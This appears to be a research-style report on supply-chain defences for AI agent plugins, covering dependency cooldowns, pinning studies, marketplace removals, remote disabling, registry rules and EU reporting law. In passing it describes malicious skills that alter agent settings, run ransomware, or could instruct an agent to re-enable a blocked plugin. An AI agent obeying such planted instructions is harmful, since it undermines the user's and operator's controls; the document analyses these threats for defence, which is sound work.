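Few projects had turned on a cooldown before GitHub made it the default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,462 active repositories with a valid Dependabot configuration among the 10,000 most-starred on GitHub. Between July 2025, when the feature became available, and April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) adopted a cooldown. Adoption rose fastest in March and April, around the time of the axios attack.

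Adopters mostly kept the settings simple. A repository can set a separate cooldown for each type of package, such as npm or Python, and the researchers counted 251 of these cooldowns. Of the 244 with a general delay, 157 used seven days, and the delays ranged from two to 42 days. Fewer than 10% set different delays for major and minor releases. No repository gave up cooldowns altogether. The few removals were mostly temporary and happened because Dependabot didn't yet support the setting for a particular type of package.

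Security was at least part of the reason in 83 of the 92 adoptions with a stated motive. In 43 of those, the maintainers were responding to a warning from a tool that checks configuration files, usually zizmor. By default zizmor flags any cooldown shorter than seven days, which may explain much of the preference for that number. Tanaka and colleagues say their results don't show that seven days, or GitHub's three, is the best delay.

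### Why pinning direct dependencies does little

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested pinning, which might seem a simpler defence than waiting. It examined how much pinning protects npm projects when developers pin only their direct dependencies, meaning the packages they list themselves.

The researchers took 10,000 popular npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm. For each project, they made two versions of its September 2022 dependency list, one with the original version ranges and one with every direct dependency pinned. They then worked out what npm would have installed on five dates over the following year, using an npm option that ignores everything published after a given date. They didn't edit either list during the simulated year, so the pinned projects received no manual updates.

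| Average per project | Original ranges | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency links that accept new releases | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| Packages present in more than one version | 22.4 | 23.5 |

The researchers use the first row to measure exposure to malicious updates, since a hijacked release could enter through any of these links. Pinning reduced this exposure by only 1% on average, while the number of vulnerable dependencies rose by 27%. A project's own pins don't reach most of these links. In the median GitHub repository, 11 direct dependencies brought in another 150 indirect ones.

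The effect depends on the size of the project. With n as the total number of direct and indirect dependencies, the fitted model for the number of open links is approximately:

change in ln(links + 1) = −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n)

Pinning removes about 15% of the open links in a project with 69 dependencies, the number of packages in Corelight's tool server. The benefit shrinks as the number of dependencies grows and reaches zero at 498 (the rounded numbers above give a slightly lower figure). Pinning increases exposure for projects with more dependencies than that, which included about 26% of the GitHub repositories.

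The increase comes from how npm handles conflicts. Suppose the email server and its encryption library both use the same helper package. If both accept a range of versions, npm can usually install one copy that suits both. If the email server pins version 1.0.0 and the library needs 1.2 or later, npm installs two copies, and each may bring in further packages that can change. Most other package managers, including those for Python, allow only one version of each package, so He and colleagues expect pinning to cause more conflicts there but not to increase exposure.

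The title overstates the result a little. The study counts places where an attack could enter, not actual attacks, and treats every package as an equally likely target. Its result also doesn't apply to lock files, which He and colleagues recommend for applications and which 44% of the GitHub repositories had.

The researchers then asked whether a few maintainers could protect everyone else. They built a network of 1.57 million npm packages and simulated an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential. On average, the malicious release could reach packages that account for 1.93% of all npm downloads. Next, they assumed that the maintainers of up to 100 well-chosen packages would pin their dependencies, review every update and promptly accept the good ones. The best choices were heavily downloaded packages that connect many others.

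| Packages defended | Direct dependencies pinned | All dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Risk falls by 12.21% | Risk falls by 51.34% |
| 100 | Risk falls by 30.09% | Risk falls by 75.81% |

The last column needs a change to npm, so that a package's lock file also applies for the people who install the package.

These gains are upper limits, because the simulation assumes that the reviewers catch every malicious update and add no delay. Most of the protection comes from their reviews, since pinning versions without reviewing updates would only leave old code in place. Reviewing updates to 100 packages is still far more realistic than expecting every npm developer to review updates.

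In uv and pnpm, a cooldown also covers indirect dependencies, so it avoids the main weakness of pinning. The user doesn't have to review anything, but someone else has to find the malicious release before the cooldown ends.

### Objections to waiting

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait rely on others to install malware first. This is a moral objection, but it also raises a practical problem, because if everyone waited, there might be no early victims to raise the alarm, and malicious releases would last longer.

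Suppose people discovered malware only through its victims. Discovery would then take twice as long if half of all users waited. In the model, with the earlier inputs, τ would rise from one day to two and the best wait from 2.3 to 3.2 days. If 90% of users waited, τ would rise to ten days and the best wait would fall to zero, because each day of delay would remove too little risk to justify getting fixes late.

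That is an extreme case, because scanners can find malware without a victim. How many people wait matters less when discovery depends more on scanning. The evidence from PyPI is mixed. PyPI received 13 reports from users about LiteLLM. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them. The same campaign attacked telnyx, where reports from a pool of trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

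The essay proposes an *upload queue* instead. The registry would hold each new release for a few days while scanners examined it and volunteers tried it, then make it available to everyone. It would also notify the maintainers, who could stop a release they hadn't made. Everyone would get the same protection without changing a setting. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A queue would need its own exemption for security fixes, which Debian's security team speeds up.

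Datadog warns that as cooldowns spread, patient attackers may also adapt by delaying the harmful behaviour until the waiting period is over. Cuttlesoft's *four supply chain attacks in three weeks is not a coincidence* (2026) describes a buyer who acquired more than 30 WordPress plugins, added a backdoor and left it dormant for eight months. A cooldown still gives scanners time to inspect dormant code, but they have to detect the malware without any harmful behaviour to observe. Delay is also risky for attackers, since every extra day gives the maintainer another chance to notice an unexpected release.

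Attackers could also exploit the exemption for security fixes. An attacker who controls a package could announce a vulnerability in the old version and present the malicious release as the urgent fix. If one in ten malicious releases got through this way, no cooldown could reduce incidents in the example to fewer than 2 per 1,000 users a year. Requiring an independently reviewed advisory would make this harder but not impossible, because the attacker could use a real flaw in the old version, and a reviewer who confirms the flaw may not examine the new release.

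AI may also shorten the time between a fix and the first attack on users who lack it. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and new code, and AI that does this quickly would raise h, even for unannounced fixes. GitHub, PyPI and Datadog all recommend cooldowns but don't measure this interval, so we can't estimate the size of the effect from their advice. In the model with τ = 1, each doubling of h shortens the best wait by about 17 hours. AI could also help scanners find malicious releases sooner, which would lower τ and shorten the necessary wait. Both changes favour cooldowns of hours or a day over a week, unless fixes are exempt.

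### Which agent plugins a cooldown can cover

Cooldown settings belong to package managers and update tools, so whether a plugin gets one depends on how it reaches the computer.

| How the code arrives | Is a cooldown available? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| uvx | Yes, through uv's `exclude-newer` setting | The user has to let urgent fixes through by hand |
| npx | It should be, through npm's `min-release-age` setting | npm versions before 11.10.0 lack the setting |
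| VS Code extensions | Yes, two hours by default | Covers automatic updates only |
| Claude Code's plugin marketplaces | Updates have a random delay of up to ten minutes, not a minimum age | A new release can install almost at once |
| Skills linked from GitHub | Only if the market records when it first saw each version | Dates in the repository are unreliable |
| Remote tool servers | No | The operator can change the code at any time |

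For uvx, PyPI recommends one setting for the whole machine, and gives three days as an example:

`exclude-newer = "P3D"`

A machine-wide setting suits tool servers because the user rarely types the launch command. A setting in one project's file is easy to bypass by accident, since a command run elsewhere doesn't read it. A three-day period moves forward automatically, unlike the fixed date described earlier. The cooldown applies only when uvx chooses packages, so it doesn't remove a bad release already in the cache.

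npx is part of npm and reads the same settings file, so npm's cooldown should also apply to the email server's `npx` line. A careful user can check by asking npx for a package released that day. Dependabot's three-day default doesn't help here, because Dependabot has no role when a host starts a server. It can still protect users indirectly if the server's author uses it.

Users should also check whether a cooldown is *strict*. Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day by default, but it installs a younger release if no older one fits the request. It would therefore install a malicious package first published that morning, because the package has no older release. If the user sets the waiting period explicitly, pnpm refuses to install the package.

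The two-hour delay in VS Code is short compared with the lifetimes above. At least half of the malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's study were still online after two hours, though those were packages, not extensions. The delay doesn't apply when a user installs an extension for the first time or clicks "Update". It also doesn't apply to extensions from some trusted publishers, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Administrators can set a longer delay for a whole company.

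A cooldown needs a trustworthy publication date, which plugins installed straight from a Git repository lack. npm and PyPI record when each release arrived, but a Git commit's date comes from the computer that made it, so an attacker can make new code look a month old. A marketplace would have to start the cooldown on the day it first detected the commit. Remote servers may have no date to count from because, as Kraishan points out, the official MCP Registry doesn't version tool definitions.

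The machine-wide cooldown partly protects a packaged plugin if its tool server starts through uvx. The cooldown applies to the server's packages, but the plugin's own files still update immediately.

For skills, a few days may not be long enough. Zenity found the cloned Paperclip skills three weeks after they turned malicious. One case can't establish the average detection time, τ, but if τ were 21 days, a three-day cooldown would keep out only 13% of malicious releases, compared with 95% if τ were one day. With τ at 21 days, the earlier inputs and no exemption for fixes, the best wait would be zero. Cooldowns became useful for npm and PyPI because many people scan those registries and report what they find. Skill markets would need similar scrutiny before a short wait could protect their users as well.

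## What removal from a marketplace does to installed copies

When a marketplace removes a malicious plugin, the copies already on users' computers usually keep working. A report that a store has "pulled" a plugin can refer to any of several acts:

- hiding the listing, so that new users don't find the plugin
- deleting a version, so that nobody can download it again
- warning the people who have it
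- disabling installed copies
- revoking what the plugin could reach, by cancelling the passwords, keys and tokens it could read

Suppose version 1.1.0 of the email server is malicious. One user has it in a launcher's cache, another installed it from a lock file, and a third has it running now. A fourth has copied a malicious email skill into an agent's skills folder. Each act affects them differently:

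| Act | Cached package | Locked installation | Copied skill folder | Running process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the listing | Still starts | Still starts | Still works | Keeps running |
| Deleting the version | Starts until the cache is gone | Starts, but a reinstall fails | Still works | Keeps running |
| Warning users | Starts until the user removes it | Starts until the user removes it | Works until the user deletes it | Runs until the user stops it |
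| Disabling installed copies | Host won't start it | Host won't start it | Host ignores it, if it recognises the copy | Stops only if the host ends the process |
| Revoking access | Starts, but old credentials fail | Starts, but old credentials fail | Works, but old credentials fail | Keeps running, but old credentials fail |

A copied skill folder is the hardest kind of installed copy to reach after a marketplace removes the skill, because it consists of ordinary text files and may have no record of where it came from. A host could compare its contents with a list of known malicious skills, but an exact comparison would miss a skill if even one word had been changed.

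### Remote disabling in browsers and VS Code

If Google finds malware in an extension, Chrome disables it on every device and the user can't turn it back on. When Google removes an extension for another rule violation, installed copies keep running. Chrome disables them only if the publisher leaves the problem unresolved for several weeks, and the user can then re-enable them. Since version 117, Chrome's settings page has also listed installed extensions that are no longer in the store. According to Google's *Bringing Safety check to the chrome://extensions page*, the user can remove such an extension or hide the warning and keep it.

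Android Authority's *This popular Chrome extension just got flagged for malware* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Chrome disabled installed copies of Save as Image Type, which converted images from web pages, and displayed a malware alert. Users suspected the extension of altering shopping links to collect commissions, but Google had not yet explained the decision.

Stores don't always disable installed copies of an extension when they delist it. Google did both on the same day for The Great Suspender, according to Tom's Guide's *Great Suspender Chrome extension yanked for malware infection*. But Palant (2023), in *How malicious extensions hide running arbitrary code*, followed up on a group of malicious extensions that Google had delisted and found the existing installations still in place.

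Firefox users can't override a full block. Mozilla's *Add-ons Blocking Process* allows blocks for critical vulnerabilities as well as deliberate violations, and Mozilla can limit a block to the affected versions. Firefox downloads the blocks as a compact encoded list, which Mozilla's *AMO Blocklist* describes.

In 2021 Mozilla blocked two add-ons, Bypass and Bypass XM, that about 455,000 people had installed. The add-ons had misused Firefox's proxy controls to stop the browser from downloading updates and new block lists. Mozilla then changed Firefox to retry such downloads over a direct connection. A malicious tool server could interfere more easily, because it can usually edit the host's settings files. A block list therefore works best before a plugin has run, and can't be relied on to clean a computer afterwards.

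VS Code automatically uninstalls an extension once Microsoft adds it to the block list. An extension can be blocked just for having a vulnerable dependency, so its author may have done nothing wrong. In 2018, attackers hid malicious code in a dependency of event-stream, a popular npm package. Maetzel (2018), in *Event-Stream Package Security Update*, listed four extensions that VS Code was still blocking seven months later, while Microsoft worked with extension authors to update their dependencies.

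### Deletion from npm and PyPI

Neither npm nor PyPI can disable an installed package. Deletion prevents further downloads from the registry, but a launcher with a cached copy can still run it. If the cache is gone and the configuration names no version, the launcher will download another release. If the configuration pins the deleted version, the server won't start, which is inconvenient but safe.

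The registries also have weaker measures. A maintainer can *yank* a PyPI release, which makes installers skip it unless someone has requested that exact version. Yanking is useful for a broken release but not for malware, since anyone who pinned the bad version can still install it. npm lets maintainers attach a deprecation warning that appears during installation, but someone whose host runs `npx` in the background may never see it.

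### What agent marketplaces can do

An entry in the official MCP Registry can have the status "deprecated" or "deleted", with an optional short message explaining the change. Under the registry's moderation policy, the maintainers delete entries for malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work. Deletion normally changes only the status, so programs can still retrieve the entry's details. The maintainers don't delete entries merely because the servers have vulnerabilities, so an unchanged status is not evidence that a server is safe.

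These states mainly inform other catalogues. The MCP Registry's guidance recommends that catalogues keep their copies of each server's status up to date, and suggests that they may want to drop deleted servers. It gives hosts no instructions about servers that users have already installed, and there is no clear evidence that any host disables a server because of either state.

The usual configuration would make such a check difficult. The email server's `npx` line names an npm package, not the registry entry where the user found it, so a host would have to save the entry's name and version at installation and look them up before each start. Marking the entry "deleted" doesn't remove the npm package, so the same line would still work on a new computer.

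ClawHub's controls also apply to listings and accounts. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes listings that moderators have held, hidden, quarantined or revoked, and advises people not to install them. Banning a publisher hides their skills and cancels their ClawHub tokens, according to OpenClaw's instructions for moderators. Cancelling those tokens does not revoke credentials that a skill stole from its users. Neither document describes a way to disable a skill that someone has already installed.

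Many copies of a skill can remain in use after moderators remove it from a marketplace. The blog Rotifer reports that ClawHub's most downloaded skill, with 311,000 downloads, disappeared from the market's download service after receiving a "Suspicious" label. The label doesn't prove malice, but the removal would not have deleted the copies users still had.

Claude Code comes closer to recalling removed plugins. Anthropic recommends that marketplace owners who remove a plugin add its name to a list of changes with the value `null`. The next time an affected user starts Claude Code, it deletes the plugin from their settings and reports that the marketplace removed it. This requires version 2.1.193 or later and can't change settings that an administrator controls. Users of third-party marketplaces may not receive the `null` entry until they refresh the catalogue by hand.

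Anthropic describes this feature as a way to tidy up after renaming or removing plugins, not as a defence against malware. The marketplace's owner, who may be the attacker, controls whether it is turned on. *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of the program's code, contains a routine that uninstalls plugins missing from their marketplace. Anthropic's marketplace documentation doesn't describe that routine, so the copy is weak evidence of what current versions do.

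Anthropic says that when a user removes a marketplace, Claude Code uninstalls every plugin that came from it. When an administrator blocks a marketplace, Claude Code refuses to install or update plugins from it, but the documentation doesn't state that it disables those already installed. Blocking a marketplace without uninstalling its plugins could therefore leave a malicious version in place and prevent users from getting the repaired one.

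### Copies that outlast removal

Each store controls only its own copies. According to *Defending Your IDE*, which cites the project's postmortem, a malicious version of the Nx Console extension was available for 11 minutes on the Visual Studio Marketplace and 33 minutes on Open VSX. Editors that use Open VSX could therefore still download it for 22 minutes after Microsoft's store had removed it. Company mirrors, forks on GitHub and shared project folders can keep copies for much longer.

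A removed plugin can also return. Google pulled an AI sidebar extension with more than 300,000 installs in January 2026, after OX Security accused it of copying people's chatbot conversations. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that the extension was back in the store by August, and that later builds no longer behaved this way. Google's rules allow a publisher to return after fixing an ordinary violation. Users of an agent plugin might want to know about an earlier removal before approving it again.

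Delisting a useful plugin can also cut off security fixes. In August 2026, Google removed the last extensions that used an older format, including the ad blocker uBlock Origin. Copies on Chrome 138 or earlier could stay installed but would no longer receive updates through the store (CyberInsider, 2026).

Parts of an old plugin version can remain even after an ordinary update. A developer at MadAppGang found six tools from a discontinued tool server in a new Claude Code session, although the settings and the plugin's cached files both showed the current version. Anyone looking for a malicious server should therefore check which tools and processes are running, not just the version number.

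### What a user must do after a compromise

Stolen credentials still work after the plugin is removed. If the email server copied a cloud key on Monday and npm deleted the package on Tuesday, the thief can still use the key from another computer on Wednesday. The thief may also have taken other keys and tokens from the computer, besides the password the user gave the server.

A thorough clean-up has five steps:

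1. Disconnect the affected computer from the network and quit the host application. Quitting the host may leave separate programs running, so disconnection matters more.
2. Use a clean device to cancel every credential the plugin could have read, then create replacements. Creating a new key doesn't necessarily cancel the old one, and changing a password may leave existing login sessions open.
3. Remove the plugin's configuration entry, cached packages and copied folders, including copies in shared projects and on other computers.
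4. Look for anything it left behind, such as start-up programs, new SSH keys and changed agent instructions. If it could run arbitrary commands, reinstalling the operating system is safer than trying to find every change.
5. Check account records for unfamiliar activity since the installation. A developer should also check for releases they didn't publish, and warn anyone whose data the plugin handled.

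The second step has to happen on a clean device because malware on the old one could copy the replacements too. The fourth step is necessary because parts of some attacks survive removal, such as the command that `project-init` added to the agent's settings. Even without an attacker, deleting files by hand may not be enough. In the forum thread *There is no way to remove a broken custom plugin*, a user reported that a faulty marketplace remained in Cursor after they deleted its folders.

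Some damage is permanent. Cancelling passwords couldn't retrieve the emails that postmark-mcp had copied. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers ran live ransomware through a skill. Removing such a skill wouldn't decrypt the user's files, so recovery would probably depend on a backup the agent couldn't reach.

Users also need to know when they have something to clean up. OpenClaw says it publicly discloses ClawHub security problems when users need to replace credentials or take other action. Some users may miss a public notice, but a host could show the warning directly to people who have the plugin installed.

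### The case against remote disabling

A store that can disable installed malware can also disable software that people depend on. In August 2026 Google removed GoFullPage, a screenshot extension with more than 11 million users, and some browsers disabled it with a warning that it was unsafe. Android Authority's *Chrome just flagged a hugely popular extension as unsafe* (2026) reports that the developer blamed an excessive response to a copyright complaint, and that Google was working to restore the extension. The warning also appeared in Brave, so Google's decision affected users of another company's browser.

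Appeals can be slow. Digital Trends describes developers whose extensions were wrongly removed from the Chrome Web Store and who had to guess which rule they had broken. Some of the extensions never returned. Suddenly shutting down an agent plugin could also interrupt a task, for example after the agent has deleted old records but before it has saved the new ones.

Governments may demand removals too. In June 2024, after a request from Russia's media regulator, Mozilla hid several anti-censorship add-ons from users in Russia, then restored them within days. People who had already installed the add-ons could keep their copies in the meantime. If Mozilla had also disabled those copies, people who relied on them to evade censorship would have lost them.

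An attacker might also take control of the block list used to remotely disable plugins. Cursor's compromised marketplace cache shows that a company's distribution system can be a target. The attacker could disable a security plugin shortly before an attack, or every plugin at once to cause disruption.

Operators can reduce these risks without giving up the power to disable installed copies. A block list should be able to stop named versions from running, but not install replacements or run commands. An attacker who seized the list could then cause outages but couldn't use it to distribute malware. The host should accept only lists signed with a key that the operator stores separately from the marketplace. Requiring two people to approve a block on a widely used plugin, and publishing the reason, would make mistakes and political pressure harder to hide.

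Mozilla already uses milder measures than a full block. Before blocking an add-on with a fixable problem, it may contact the developer and allow three days for a reply. It also designed a *soft block*, which disables an add-on but lets the user turn it back on. Under Mozilla's plan, a soft block also prevents new installations of the blocked version and automatically moves existing users to a safe version if they allow updates. A soft block would suit an email server with a serious accidental flaw, but not a server that steals passwords, which justifies a full block.

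In an agent, only a person should be able to override the block on a plugin, through a screen that the agent can't operate. Otherwise a malicious skill could instruct the agent to turn the plugin back on.

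## Which registry rules would help, and who would enforce them

Researchers and registry operators have proposed many rules for plugin registries. Seven of them, each in a fairly strict form, cover most of the proposals:

- **Verified publishers:** the publisher proves control of an account or domain, and the registry records the account's permanent number.
- **Fixed versions:** nobody can alter a published release, and a hash-checked lock file covers its dependencies.
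- **Recorded tool definitions:** the registry stores each version's definitions, and the host application compares them with what the server offers.
- **Renewed consent:** the user has to agree again when a plugin gets a new owner or a remote server moves to a new address.
- **Cooldown:** the installer waits three days before accepting any release, including a plugin's first, unless it is a confirmed security fix.
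- **Contact and label:** every plugin lists someone who handles security reports, and users see a warning if nobody maintains it.
- **Remote disabling:** the host application can switch off installed copies, and the publisher can appeal.

The tables below show how these rules might have affected six cases. "Prevents" means users would have avoided the harm. "Shortens" means the harm would have ended sooner or reached fewer people. The studies of reclaimed repositories, drifting dependencies and changed addresses did not confirm any attacks, so the verdicts in those columns are for a hypothetical attack that exploits the weakness. All the verdicts are judgements, since nobody has tried the rules on real incidents.

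| Rule | ClawHub campaigns | postmark-mcp | Reclaimed skill repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified publishers | Nothing: the attackers controlled their own accounts | Shortens: the name would lack Postmark's domain, so some users would avoid it | Prevents: the newcomer's account number doesn't match |
| Fixed versions | Nothing: the first version was already malicious | Shortens: protects users locked to a clean version until they update | Prevents: users keep getting the original files |
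| Recorded tool definitions | Nothing: skills don't define tools | Nothing: only the code changed | Nothing: skills don't define tools |
| Renewed consent | Nothing: no owner changed | Nothing: the owner stayed the same | Shortens: users learn of the new owner, but some agree anyway |
| Cooldown | Shortens: researchers reported the mass uploads within days | Nothing, unless someone finds the added line in three days | Shortens, if scanners notice the new files in time |
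| Contact and label | Nothing: the contact would be the attacker | Nothing: the contact would be the attacker | Nothing: an author with a new username hasn't abandoned the plugin |
| Remote disabling | Shortens: stops the skills, but not malware they have already installed | Shortens: stops copies that npm can't reach | Shortens: stops copies of the attacker's files |

| Rule | Drifting dependencies | Changed server addresses | Abandoned SQLite server |
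|---|---|---|---|
| Verified publishers | Nothing: the check doesn't cover the authors of dependencies | Nothing: a thief with the publisher's account passes | Nothing: Anthropic was the real publisher |
| Fixed versions | Prevents: a new release can't enter unnoticed | Nothing: the code runs on someone else's machine | Nothing: the flaw stays in place |
| Recorded tool definitions | Nothing: a dependency can change behind the same definition | Shortens: reveals a new operator who alters the tools | Nothing: the flaw is in the code |
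| Renewed consent | Nothing: a stolen account looks like the same owner | Shortens: warns users before the move, but some agree anyway | Nothing: no owner changed |
| Cooldown | Shortens: most hijacked releases disappear first | Shortens: the host can delay the move to the new address | Nothing: no fix exists |
| Contact and label | Nothing: the packages have active maintainers | Nothing: users ask about a move only if they notice it | Shortens: some users would switch, but owners of copies may not see the label |
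| Remote disabling | Shortens: the host can block servers with the bad package | Shortens: the host can refuse to connect | Shortens: reaches the original server, but not renamed copies |

Only three of the 42 verdicts are "prevents", and two of those are for fixed versions. Remote disabling is the only rule that helps in all six cases, but it can't prevent harm because someone has to discover the problem first. The two rules work well together because fixed versions keep bad code out, and remote disabling deals with bad code that somebody locked in by mistake.

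Recorded tool definitions help in only one of the six cases. That count understates their value, because they would help most when an honest server's update lets the agent do more than the user approved, and none of the six cases involves such an update.

None of the seven rules would have prevented the ClawHub campaigns. A limit on uploads from new accounts might have done more than any of them. If ClawHub had allowed each new account ten skills a week, the publisher of 354 malicious skills would have needed 36 accounts to upload them all in one week. Attackers can open 36 accounts, but that takes longer and gives moderators a pattern to look for.

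### Who has to act

Most of the rules need more than one organisation to carry them out:

| Rule | A catalogue such as the MCP Registry | Package registry or skill market | Host application | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified publishers | Checks names in its listings | Checks names of packages and skills | Shows the verified name | Approves particular publishers |
| Fixed versions | Can require an exact version and hash | Refuses to replace a release | Checks the hash before starting the plugin | Can supply packages from its own mirror |
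| Recorded tool definitions | Can store them | Can store them | Compares them with the running server | Can compare them in a gateway |
| Renewed consent | Can announce a new owner or address | Can announce a new owner | Asks the user | Can refuse for everyone |
| Cooldown | Can date a new address | Dates each release | Waits, or has the launcher wait | Can set the wait on every machine |
| Contact and label | Can require and display them | Can require and display them | Warns people who already have the plugin | Finds a replacement |
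| Remote disabling | Can publish a block list and hear appeals | Can stop new downloads | Stops the plugin | Can remove it from company machines |

The host application has a task in every row, and only the employer has comparable control over what runs on the computer. For npm packages, fixed versions also require the change to npm that He and colleagues propose, which would make an author's lock file apply to users too.

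The MCP Registry has little power over installed servers because it stores only pointers to code, and the email server's `npx` line fetches code directly from npm. Under Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, the maintainers' work formally excludes hosting or running server code and choosing between servers for users.

The limit was partly a decision about what to build first. The security company Socket quotes Tadas Antanavicius, one of the MCP Registry's two leads, as saying the project would defer code scanning to later versions.

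The maintainers control what a new entry must contain, so they could require a security contact or a package hash in every future version. Publishers who wanted a listing would have to comply, but a publisher could still skip the registry and give users the `npx` command directly.

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* says a registry entry's details generally can't change after publication, except for its status. A publisher who moves a remote server therefore has to publish a new version, which leaves a useful dated record of the move. Kraishan suggests that the registry also publish the differences between versions in a form that host applications can read. Even without this, hosts could record each server's address and package hash on first use and report any change.

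Even a host that monitors server addresses can miss a new operator. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that some of the 15,465 listed MCP servers OX Security examined used expired domains. Anyone who registers such a domain can receive the agents' calls at the old address without any change in the registry. Other servers used consumer tunnels, which relay traffic to a program on someone's own computer. A registry could catch expired domains by rechecking them regularly, but it would have more trouble identifying who runs a server behind a tunnel.

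### One registry, several, or a private list

| | One central registry | Several federated registries | Private approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove a plugin | One operator, for everyone | Each operator, for its own users | The employer, for its staff |
| Who suffers from a mistake or break-in | Everyone | Users of one registry | One organisation |
| How strict vetting can be | As strict as one operator can afford | Varies | As strict as the employer wants |
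| Main weakness | One gatekeeper | Operators may disagree or ignore removals | Doesn't protect people outside the organisation |

MCP has a central registry that feeds public marketplaces, which its maintainers call subregistries, and companies can build private ones from the same data. According to the documentation, subregistries are expected to copy new entries about once an hour, so a deletion could spread quickly, but each subregistry's operator decides whether to drop the deleted server.

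Subregistries can add scan results to each entry in a common format, but this doesn't make the results comparable. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July study in which existing scanners labelled 96.89% of MCP servers risky, while Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. The July study calls the existing scanners' warnings unreliable. Schipper also notes that security scores almost never reveal when nobody has read a server's source code, so an entry that reports "0 vulnerabilities found" could mean a careful review or none.

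Private lists offer the most protection, because an employer can approve exact versions and stop everything else from running. They can also include internal servers, which the official registry doesn't accept. But the official registry's maintainers don't support outside use of their software, so an employer has to build its own registry or buy one. JFrog's *From Agentic Risk to Agentic Confidence* advertises one such product. The employer also has to review updates promptly, or the approved versions will be old ones with known flaws.

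### What current policies require

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive" and tells readers to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". It counts repeated submissions of the same server under different names as spam, which would have covered many of the ClawHub uploads. It also bans "hacking tools" without defining them, which could affect honest security testers. A publisher can appeal by opening a public GitHub issue that names the server and explains the mistake, but the policy sets no deadline for a reply.

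The fullest published standard for registries comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Cable and Steindler (2024), in *Principles for Package Repository Security*, define four levels of maturity:

| Level | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Very little security |
| 1 | Two-factor login with one-time codes, steps against look-alike names, installation by exact version or hash |
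| 2 | Support for phishing-resistant login, malware detection, a ban on replacing published versions |
| 3 | Two-factor login for every maintainer, short-lived publishing credentials, provenance, machine-readable malware advisories |

Level 1 accepts one-time codes, and the phishing of debug and chalk's maintainer suggests that this is too weak for popular packages. Level 3 requires phishing-resistant login for critical packages. Level 2 requires registries to detect when the domain in a maintainer's email address has expired, which would have blocked the takeover of the Python package ctx.

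The principles cover publishers' accounts and fixed versions well but omit cooldowns, tool definitions, notices about new owners and the disabling of installed copies. These gaps are understandable, because Cable and Steindler wrote the principles nine months before MCP appeared and labelled them version 0.1. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, helped publish them and calls the levels voluntary, so registries don't have to follow them.

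The rules of the main marketplaces vary:

| Marketplace | A rule it already applies | A gap |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Verified names | Doesn't record tool definitions |
| ClawHub | Serves a fixed copy of each skill and scans it | Documents no way to disable installed skills |
| Claude Code's community marketplace | Ties each plugin to one commit | Packages that a launcher fetches can still change |
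| ChatGPT | Stores reviewed tool definitions | The developer can change the live server behind them |
| VS Code Marketplace | Two-hour cooldown and a block list | Extensions don't have to declare permissions |
| Chrome Web Store | Asks again when an update needs more permissions, and disables malware | Developers report slow appeals |

Five of the seven rules are already in use in some form, so the main problem is that no marketplace combines them. npm and the MCP Registry partly provide a label for abandoned plugins by letting publishers mark entries as deprecated, but a publisher who has disappeared won't do so. Renewed consent after a change of owner seems to have the least precedent.

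### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of its obligations start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report serious problems since 11 September 2026. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

The act is European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). It requires reports about two kinds of event:

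| | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning about it | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within a month after the fuller notification |

An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code on users' computers. If attackers took over Cyberhaven's extension today, the company would have to warn the authorities within a day, assuming it sells the product in the EU. Manufacturers also have to tell affected users about the incident and how to protect themselves. If a manufacturer doesn't, the authorities can.

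These deadlines depend on when the company learned of the problem, which may be hard to establish. According to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU's reporting website doesn't yet record that moment. The company has to prove the timing from its own files.

Whether a plugin falls under the law depends mainly on who supplies it and why. The table applies the text, and the European Commission's non-binding guidance as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains it, to the email server:

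| Who offers the email server | Likely position |
|---|---|
| An individual, as free open-source software with a donation link | Outside the law |
| A company that charges for it | Manufacturer, with full duties |
| An email company that gives it away to sell its paid service | Probably a manufacturer |
| A foundation that supports its development for commercial use | Open-source steward, with lighter duties |
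| A company that runs it only as a remote service | Usually outside, unless the service is a necessary part of a product the company supplies |
| A marketplace that only hosts it | Not a distributor |

The law has a separate category, *open-source stewards*, for organisations that support free software over the long term without selling it. According to the unofficial summary *Open-source steward*, stewards have to write a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with authorities, but they don't need the CE mark that manufacturers put on compliant products. heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* adds that stewards don't face administrative fines. Individuals can't be stewards, and OpenSSF (2025) expects that only some projects will have one, so many free plugins will have nobody with a legal duty to maintain them.

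The act places few duties on marketplaces. Hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it to the market. A marketplace becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially, as a store that sells plugins might. The MCP Registry doesn't host the software it lists, so it is less likely than npm to count as a distributor.

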